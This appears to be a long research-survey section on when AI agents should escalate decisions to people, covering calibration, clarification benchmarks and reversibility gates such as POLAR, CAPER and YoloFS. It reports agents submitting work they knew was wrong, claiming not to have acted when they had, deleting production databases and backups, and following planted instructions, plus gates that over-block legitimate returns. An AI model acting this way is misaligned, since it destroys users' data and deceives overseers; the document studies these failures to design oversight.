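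Statistical guarantees depend on new cases resembling old ones. Conformal prediction, for example, produces a set of plausible answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a company has 99 past cases and scores each by how badly the right answer fitted the model's output. For a 90% guarantee, it sets the limit at the 90th lowest score and, for each new case, keeps every answer that scores no higher. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, a condition statisticians call exchangeability, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the limit 90% of the time. When the company moves its agent to unfamiliar servers, right answers may fit worse, and perhaps 30% of them will fall outside the limit instead of 10%.

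This problem cannot be seen in the calculation, but it may have visible symptoms. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested models calibrated on one dataset and run on another. In all 12 combinations tested, between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, meaning that no answer fell within the limit. Empty sets should be rare, so an organisation could watch for them and send those cases to a person without waiting to learn the right answers. The change of dataset was severe, however, and a milder change might leave the sets looking normal.

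Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to past cases whose prompts are close in meaning to the new ones. The method needs prompts from the new setting but not their answers. When few past cases are similar, ordinary weighting can produce a set containing every possible answer, which for an agent would mean escalating everything. The researchers limit the weights to avoid this.

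Weighting can correct for a new mix of cases, but the standard guarantee assumes that the same prompt has the same right answers in both settings. "Delete the database called test_copy" may be harmless at one company and disastrous at another that uses that name for a live system. Weighting by the wording of the request cannot account for this difference, because the wording is the same at both companies.

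Ordinary confidence thresholds have the same problem. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs and on tissue samples from a different hospital. The more the images differed from the training data, the worse the classifiers became at abstaining on the cases they got wrong. Sánchez's test suggests that language models have this problem too. When he put the relevant documents in a larger folder, the accuracy of the answers Fable 5 gave with at least 90% confidence fell from 94.8% to 88.9%, while its average confidence in them fell by only one percentage point.

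### Which remedies change the ranking

Rescaling has little effect on escalation because the risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the cases. Rabanser and Papernot note that temperature scaling, a common method that softens all of a model's probabilities by one factor, can reorder only a few cases. Sorting confidence into a few broad bands is worse than doing nothing because it creates ties, and the choice among tied cases is arbitrary.

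Measurements from two other studies can be compared with the results of Kaddour and colleagues. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) applied temperature scaling to 554 decisions by GPT-4.1. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimated a model's confidence from its past experience instead of asking the model for it.

| Remedy and model | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
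|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| Temperature scaling, GPT-4.1 | 0.44 → 0.16 | 0.64 → 0.62 |
| Looking for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Looking for bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Past experience, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 → 0.02 | 0.79 → 0.82 |

Every remedy improved the scale, but only those in the last two rows improved the ranking. *Confidence Comes from Experience* also warns that some correction methods reach an ECE near zero merely by flattening the scores. A vendor's low calibration error therefore does not show that the system can choose which cases to escalate.

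Training an agent on its own results can have the same limitation. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents practised simulated household tasks and learned to predict whether each step would succeed. Their average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the actual success rate of 5.7%. Much of that improvement came from learning that steps rarely succeed, and the training did little to help the agents identify which whole tasks would fail.

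Better rankings generally require more information or a second opinion. Rabanser and Papernot got the largest improvement by averaging five separately trained networks, whose outputs tend to differ on cases that any one of them might get wrong with high confidence. Separating kinds of uncertainty may also help. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent report uncertainty about the request separately from uncertainty about its action, since an agent can have high confidence in an action without detecting that the user left something out.

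Rescaling would lower the agent's confidence in the database deletion (96%) and the harmless file edit (97%) together. To bring its confidence in the deletion well below its confidence in the edit, the system needs a fact the agent lacked, such as an inventory that lists the database as live.

A designer can test whether a system's confidence leaves out information of this kind. Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the system's own confidence does, a better ranking of decisions is possible. The test needs known outcomes for both confident and doubtful decisions, but a system that sends people only the doubtful ones doesn't collect outcomes for the confident ones.

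## Agents that stop to ask during a task

In most of the cases discussed so far, a system proposes one answer or action, and a person may check it. An agent makes many decisions in the course of one task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the run. Requiring approval for every action would have produced 98 prompts, with the wrong recipient's name in one of them. Asking one question about who should get the message could have prevented the mistake, if the agent had recognized the need to ask.

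An agent may find a reason to ask only after it has started work. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in an invoicing program. The request looks complete, but the agent later finds that the code rounds the tax on each item while the test rounds the total, and nothing in the project shows which is right. If the agent picks one and continues, the rest of its work depends on that guess.

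Chow's rule gives a rough idea of when to ask. Suppose a question costs 1, and redoing each later step that depends on the answer costs 0.2. With n dependent steps, a wrong guess costs 0.2n, so the agent should ask when its confidence p in the guess satisfies

$$p < 1-\frac{1}{0.2\,n} = 1-\frac{5}{n}$$

An agent should be at least 50% confident to guess rather than ask when 10 steps depend on the answer, and at least 95% confident when 100 do. An agent that is 80% sure of the rounding rule should therefore guess in the short task and ask in the long one. These thresholds assume that someone notices a wrong guess and that the agent can redo the work.

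The best time for an agent to ask is usually after it has looked for the answer itself and before it builds on a guess. Asking everything at the start doesn't work, because the agent doesn't yet know what is missing. It would also interrupt the developer with questions the agent might be able to answer by reading the next file.

### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

An agent told to "find me a shirt" may have low confidence because the shop sells hundreds of similar shirts or because the user didn't mention a colour. Searching more carefully helps in the first case, but only the user can supply the colour. A single confidence figure doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

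Matsnev therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step. Action confidence is the agent's estimate that its next action makes progress, given its understanding of the task. Request uncertainty is 0 if the user's goal is fully specified, 0.5 if at least one detail is open and 1 if critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting. The agent reports request uncertainty before it chooses an action, so that the number can affect the choice.

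Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately vague. The agents were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of an agent's clarification requests that concerned vague tasks) and recall (the share of vague tasks on which it asked). On household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68, 73% higher than with a single confidence figure. But an agent that asked on every task would score 0.67, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. On shopping tasks, the average was only 0.46.

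Accuracy is a fairer measure here, since always asking would score 50%. The agents correctly decided whether to ask on 68% of household tasks and 49% of shopping tasks. GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the vague shopping requests, while GPT-5.1 asked about 11%. Separating the two kinds of doubt seems useful, but a prompt alone did not make these models good at noticing vague requests.

Neither number would have prevented the deletion of the customer records in the earlier example, because the agent was confident in the deletion and had no reason to think the request vague. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the question to reduce doubt about the user's goal and to improve what it does next. A question interrupts the user for no benefit if every reading of the request leads to the same action.

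Robotics researchers had already worked on a similar problem in 2023, when Ren and colleagues presented KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may see one plastic bowl and one metal bowl. The model scores several possible actions, and conformal prediction keeps the plausible ones. The robot acts if only one remains and asks a person to choose if several do. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrated on whole tasks so that the conformal guarantee covered the entire task, not just each step.

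KnowNo's prediction set grows both when the person's wishes are unclear and when the model is unsure, so its size doesn't show which is the cause. The method also depends on a short list of candidate actions that includes a correct one. Such a list is much harder to produce for a coding agent, which can write any command.

### HiL-Bench: finding planted gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested whether agents notice missing information while they work. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, they adapted 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. They planted 1,131 gaps, three to five in each task, by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. In one query, for example, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how quick.

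The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. The tool uses a language model that compares each question with the list of planted gaps, returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues call this skill selective escalation. By the definitions used earlier, it is closer to asking for advice, because the agent still decides what to do with each answer.

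Many of the gaps become visible only during the task. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% with just the task description. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, may ask | Gaps resolved | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, may ask | Gaps resolved |
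|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually went ahead on a wrong belief. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them targeted a gap. Even when it could ask, Opus 4.6 had 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of these, it recognised that something was wrong and submitted its work anyway.

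To penalise both silence and pestering, the researchers use a score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps resolved:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions to resolve four of the gaps, its precision is 8% and its recall is 80%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

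Ask-F1 does not weigh the burden of questions against the damage from errors. An agent that asks one good question and leaves the other four gaps open has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, for a score of 33.3%. If each question meant a loss of 1 and each open gap a loss of 50, this agent's total loss would be 201, compared with 100 for the agent that asked 50 questions. Ask-F1 still ranks the first agent higher. An organisation where errors do a lot of damage should look at recall and the number of questions separately.

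### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The model gained 0.3 for each question that found a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

These rewards imply a threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, finding one more adds 0.3 plus 0.25, or 0.55, and a wasted question subtracts 0.1. A question therefore raises the expected reward whenever its chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%. This weighting treats one useful answer as worth more than five wasted interruptions. A team that wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty.

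Training a separate model on 120 tasks of each type improved precision, recall and task success on held-out tasks. The model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking in software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the models learned something general about noticing gaps, although each held-out set had only 30 tasks and the same team created the gaps.

Newer models do far better without this particular training. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Opus 4.6 scored 38% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so leaderboard scores are comparable only with each other. Within the leaderboard, the best score has roughly doubled since Opus 4.6.

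With full information, the four older models solved between 77% and 87% of the same tasks, averaged over the two types. The best new models do about as well when information is missing, and would presumably do better with full information. On a revised set of fully specified software tasks, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page lists top scores of about 99%. Missing information therefore probably still lowers the best models' scores, but no longer causes the collapse reported in April.

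### Noticing the problem after acting

HiL-Bench tests whether an agent asks, but a question can also come too late. In one task from *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user tells a travel agent program to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Seven of the 17 tested models cancelled the flight before raising the problem with the rebooking instructions, and an honest message afterwards doesn't restore the seat.

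The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should act. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, means it should refuse or ask. A model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. A model that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses, because each fails one version of every pair. A model that acts at random with probability a, whatever the task, passes a pair with probability a(1 − a), which is never more than 25%.

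The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. But Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and 65.4% of those where it should stop, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. An organisation choosing between them would need to know which kind of mistake would do it more harm, which the paired score doesn't measure. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2026, so current ones may do better.

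Changing the order of steps would prevent some of these failures. For example, the travel program could check for available seats, which changes nothing, before cancelling anything. But in 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the task, the agent had already seen the evidence and went ahead anyway, so at most about a quarter of those failures came from not looking.

The models were also no more careful when their actions had consequences. They correctly held back in 58.5% of cases where the task would have changed something, and in 61.8% where it only required a report. Three models attempted a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money. Under Chow's rule, a model should be more cautious when an error would do more harm, but these results suggest that designers can't rely on models to do this on their own.

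In 17.8% of the cases where the agents should have stopped, they held back without clearly refusing or asking. In another 2.6%, they acted and then said they had not.

### Rules the user never mentioned

An unstated rule is the hardest gap in a task's instructions for an agent to notice. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They did 20,160 runs, using five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees). A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed all the original constraints, including any it hadn't been told.

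Agents that asked for clarification received no reply. To estimate how much an answer would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task.

| Version of the task | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if users had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
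| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent often gets stuck when the goal is missing, which gives it a reason to ask. When a constraint is missing, the agent can carry on without asking. Agents finished these tasks as often as fully specified ones, but every finished run broke a rule. The small estimated gain implies that they asked in only about one run in twenty.

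The test is harsh, because no one can knowingly obey a rule they haven't heard. But it shows where an agent's questions are a poor substitute for a gate. A gate on access to protected files would stop the agent whether or not it had any sign that a rule existed, and the reviewer might know the rule.

How often agents ask also depends on the harness. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. An organisation that tests how often a model asks in one harness should therefore test it again before moving the model to another.

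### When Claude Code stops and when users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence from ordinary use. In February, before auto mode became the default, the company published an analysis of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and 500,000 interruptions by users. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. Claude classified the reasons, and these were the most common:

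| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
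| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. An agent that can tell when it is unsure would be expected to behave this way. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and the study didn't check whether the questions were useful.

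User interruptions are a rough measure of how often the agent should have asked a question but didn't. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. If 32% of interruptions in both groups supplied context or corrections, users stepped in for that reason in roughly 2–3% of turns. This estimate includes some plain mistakes that no question would have prevented. It may also miss some cases where the agent should have asked, because users can only interrupt when they notice a problem, and experienced users let the agent run without approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

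### How planted gaps differ from real ones

A failure rate of 2–3% of turns is far lower than the rate on HiL-Bench, where the older models failed most tasks. Much of the difference comes from the benchmark's design. Every gap is essential, and a single unresolved one fails the whole task. The designers also rejected any gap that an experienced developer could guess, such as a usual number of retries.

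The number of gaps alone can account for most of the collapse. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of gaps in database tasks, which had four on average. If it resolved each gap independently, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% of tasks it actually solved. In a real task with one gap, the same agent would ask the right question more often than not.

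The simulated person is also less helpful than a colleague. It answers a broad question with "irrelevant question" and resolves only one gap at a time. In validation, it rejected 9% of valid questions. A real developer might answer the broad question, mention something else the agent needs, or interrupt when the work goes wrong.

In other respects, the benchmark makes asking easier than it is in practice. The instructions tell the agent to ask a knowledgeable person about anything it can't resolve. That person replies at once, always knows the answer and never tires of questions. Real users are sometimes away or unsure what they want. Every task also has gaps, so an agent that learns to expect them will do well on the benchmark but might pester users whose requests are complete. The pairs in AgentAbstain guard against this.

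HiL-Bench also leaves out the most common reason Claude Code stopped, which was to offer a choice of approaches. Its planted gaps each have exactly one right answer, so they don't represent choices between sound designs, which may have no right answer until the user picks one. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will fail to ask in real use.

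### Learning when a user wants to be asked

People differ in how often they want to hear from an agent. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 developers. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Hedwig* also cites a study in which 81% of 48 people preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end.

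Their coding agent, Hedwig, learns these preferences from each developer's decisions. A small statistical model scores every proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity, earlier approvals and denials, and the language model's own confidence. Depending on the score, Hedwig proceeds, proceeds but flags the action for later inspection, or stops to ask. The scoring model updates after each decision. For example, three denials on one file make Hedwig more cautious there, and five approvals on another make it ask less often.

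The researchers invented a cautious developer and compared how Hedwig and Claude Code handled 11 changes to a small program for that developer. An AI judge decided that four of the changes needed a check-in. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, stopped for two of the four and for no others. For an invented permissive developer, the judge required no check-ins, but Hedwig still stopped four times, while Claude Code never stopped. The test is too small to show that learned preferences work better than written ones, and no real developer took part.

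Learning from approvals also treats an approval as evidence that the developer considered the action safe, a weakness that the test couldn't reveal. Claude Code's users approve about 97% of requests, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. In the Hedwig test, an approval rate of 90% was enough to mark a developer as wanting fewer check-ins. A developer who approves prompts without reading them would teach the agent to ask less often.

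Hedwig limits this risk by keeping some rules outside the learned part. If the developer forbids changes to the production settings folder, the program around the model enforces the ban no matter how many other changes the developer has approved.

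## Escalating irreversible actions whatever the confidence

Hedwig enforces its ban on changes to production settings regardless of the agent's confidence. The argument for treating irreversible actions the same way is that a mistake nobody can undo does its full harm, rather than only requiring a repair.

Suppose an agent is 99% confident in each of two actions, and asking for a review carries a loss of 1. A mistake in the repairable action would mean a loss of 2, and a mistake in the irreversible action would mean a permanent loss of 500. The expected loss from acting without a review is 0.02 for the repairable action and 5 for the irreversible one. If the reviewer is perfect, the agent should ask only about the irreversible action, because only there does the expected loss exceed the loss from a review.

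Under Chow's rule, the agent can skip review if its chance of being right is above 50% for the repairable action and above 99.8% for the irreversible one. If its true chance lies anywhere between those figures, only the irreversible action needs review. For example, an agent that states 99% confidence might be right only 89% of the time. The repairable action then has an expected loss of 0.22, still less than that of a review, while the irreversible one has an expected loss of 55. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent is right more than 99.8% of the time on the irreversible action would take about 1,500 past actions of that kind without an error.

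Most of these reviews will be false alarms, which is acceptable if irreversible actions are rare. In Anthropic's study of agents in ordinary use, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The value of review also depends on the reviewer's skill. If the agent really is right 99% of the time, review is worthwhile only if the reviewer stops more than one in five wrong actions, and Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than that.

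The repair cost of 2 applies only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If one mistake in ten goes unnoticed and costs 500, the average mistake costs 51.8, and the threshold for the "repairable" action rises from 50% to 98%. An irreversible mistake can also cost more than its immediate damage. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step limits every later correction, so its cost includes how it constrains the rest of the task.

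The argument supports reviewing irreversible actions whose possible loss is large, not every irreversible action, because irreversibility is different from harm. Nobody can unsend a thank-you note, but a badly worded one does little damage. A day-long outage can do a great deal of damage before someone ends it.

### Sorting actions by how far someone can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action, each with a default policy. The examples below are illustrations.

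| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Booking a ticket that has a cancellation fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing someone's access rights | Ask every time |
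| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending confidential data to an outsider | Never act without explicit authorization |

An action belongs in R1 only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action with several effects is classed by its worst one. The software puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4.

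In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use four similar classes to work out what happens when a user changes their mind partway through a task. An action that only reads needs no undoing, and a reversible one takes as much effort to undo as its inverse takes to run. A compensable action leaves a loss that no method can avoid, and an irreversible one can make the new request impossible to satisfy in full. Once the agent has acted, better planning can't reduce the effort or the losses.

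Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn such classes into a score. Before an agent changes anything, their program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change, using a table of undo relations that a person has written by hand. An exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensating step loses points for what it fails to restore, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence π takes the score of its weakest step u:

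$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

The gate blocks any action that scores below 0.80. For instance, if undoing a change takes one step that scores 0.99 and a cancellation that scores 0.855, the change gets the lower of the two scores, 0.855, and goes ahead.

In simulated customer service tests of six models across three kinds of business, the gate raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations. It helped four of the six models on airline tasks but lowered the scores of five on retail tasks, where it often blocked returns and exchanges that customers could legitimately want. A version of the gate that refused almost every change gained about as much on airline tasks as the full version, so the search for an undo sequence may have contributed little. The scores measure task completion rather than how much harm the gate prevented.

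A customer may want an irreversible return, which is a good reason to ask about such actions instead of refusing them. POLAR has a setting that asks for confirmation, but Kang and colleagues report no verified results for it.

The result also depends on who does the sorting. Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI model. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

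### Four hard cases

Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis to a stranger. A gate on email must therefore either check the recipient and the content or treat every outgoing message as irreversible, which produces false alarms.

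Suppose an AI system is 99% confident that it should delete a database, but doesn't know how old the latest backup is. The company adds records worth 5 each day, and restoring the backup costs perhaps 2. A mistaken deletion would cost 7 if the backup is one day old and 302 if it is 60 days old. The expected costs are 0.07 and 3.02, so a review that costs 1 is worthwhile only in the second case.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a saved copy lowers an action's class only if the system confirms the copy beforehand. An agent can often look up a backup's date itself, but the date doesn't prove that the backup will restore. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production system for a test one and destroyed its database, and that backups recovered only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised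 AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, another agent erased months of work on a finished season. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the backups along with the database.

A disclosure stays in R4 whatever the system has saved, because restoring a backup can't make a recipient forget what they have read. Disclosures are hard to recognise because a leak may consist of a harmless-looking read followed by a harmless-looking request to a website. Waghmare and Sufi's guard therefore tracks the session. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

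The researchers applied this guard to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs, planted instructions had led the agent to do something harmful, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of these.

| Rule for asking | Harmful actions it would have stopped to ask about | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
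| Ask about every action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

All 11 of the extra attacks the guard caught came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The guard covered more attacks than asking about every change did, but it didn't reduce the number of prompts. Asking only about severe actions removed about 43% of the prompts but missed half of the attacks that had been caught. Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily save reviewers' time.

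**Many small reversible steps.** An agent that misunderstands a naming rule might rename 300 files, each of which would cost 2 to fix. At 99% confidence, the expected cost of one renaming is 0.02, too little to justify a review. But if the same misunderstanding affects all 300 files, the repair costs 600, more than the irreversible loss in the opening example. Reviewing the batch once costs 1 and saves an expected 6, while reviewing every step would cost 300. POLAR's score would miss this problem, because even the weakest of 300 easily reversed steps scores well.

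One step can also remove the means of undoing another. An agent might cut the time a server keeps backups from 30 days to one, a setting anyone can change back, and then delete a folder that is still in last night's backup. Two days later, the folder can't be recovered. A gate can catch such sequences only if it tracks the agent's cumulative changes and what undoing each one depends on.

### When the command doesn't show its effects

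A coding agent mostly acts through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to remove old build files and recompile a program, and proposes "make clean && make". The first half runs whatever cleaning instructions the project's Makefile contains. In one project those instructions delete only the build folder, which the computer can regenerate, but in another they delete the source code and the project's history. The command is the same in both, so a rule that classifies commands by their text will get one of the two projects wrong.

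Their system, CAPER, therefore runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's container, a sandbox with no network access, then runs the command there, traces its effects and withholds the output from the agent. It turns the trace into a short report, which lists changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys. An AI reviewer compares the report with the user's request. If the reviewer allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If the reviewer blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

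In one test, a user asked for a database migration, but the command for it would also have dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the AI reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six existing systems on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which the obvious way to fulfil a request causes harm. YoloFS-Ext, which they built from an earlier test suite, has 102 tasks in which the tool that the user names secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task is paired with a version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. All runs in the table used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent.

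| System | SABER: ended in harm | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
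| YoloFS (staging) | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A further comparison suggests the effects report matters more than strictness. Without the report, CAPER's AI reviewer let 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model instead predicted the effects from the files, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with observed effects, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Observing the effects therefore mainly removed false alarms. It also requires a capable reviewer. With a weaker one, the report reduced blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

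The hidden harms in YoloFS-Ext are all changes to files, so a list of changed files is well suited to revealing them. CAPER's gains on SABER were uneven. Compared with auto mode, it lowered the rate of information leaks from 18.5% to 4.3% and that of code tampering from 17.5% to 2.6%. But the rate of data destruction was 14.3% with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode, so trial runs did not reduce one of the harms that irreversibility rules most need to prevent. The agent also completed fewer SABER tasks with CAPER than it did without approval.

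The extra time is small. The AI reviewer's median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 to a blocked one. Wu and colleagues did not test whether an effects report helps human reviewers, but it might, since people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues stopped more malicious requests when the prompt displayed the combined consequence.

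### Making actions reversible instead of asking about them

If a tool keeps deleted records for 30 days, people can restore records deleted by mistake, so deletions don't need prior approval. Zhai and colleagues argue that designers can reduce the harm from irreversibility only by changing the tools or the workflow. Designers can give tools a way to compensate for their effects, make actions reversible by default, or postpone irreversible steps to the end of a task.

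In the opening example, a snapshot means that a mistake leads to a repair of 2 instead of a loss of 500, so the expected loss from acting falls from 5 to 0.02. If one mistake in ten goes unnoticed, the expected loss is still only 0.52. A reviewer would have to stop about 90% of wrong actions to do as well, even before counting the reviewer's time. A reliable undo protects better than most of the human approval measured so far.

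It also reduces the work lost when someone changes their mind. Zhai and colleagues interrupted agents in simulated tasks with a new instruction that contradicted something they had already done. One method undid everything and started again, while the other went back only to the earliest action that conflicted with the new instruction. The results were about equally good, but starting again threw away 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.8 for the other method.

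Staging applies this idea to files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user commits them. It shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the agent went back at least once in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those 66 ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which it never went back, 33 ended in harm. These results leave out the user's final review, which might have caught some of the harm the agent missed. They show that an agent often fails to notice its own mistakes even with a list of its changes.

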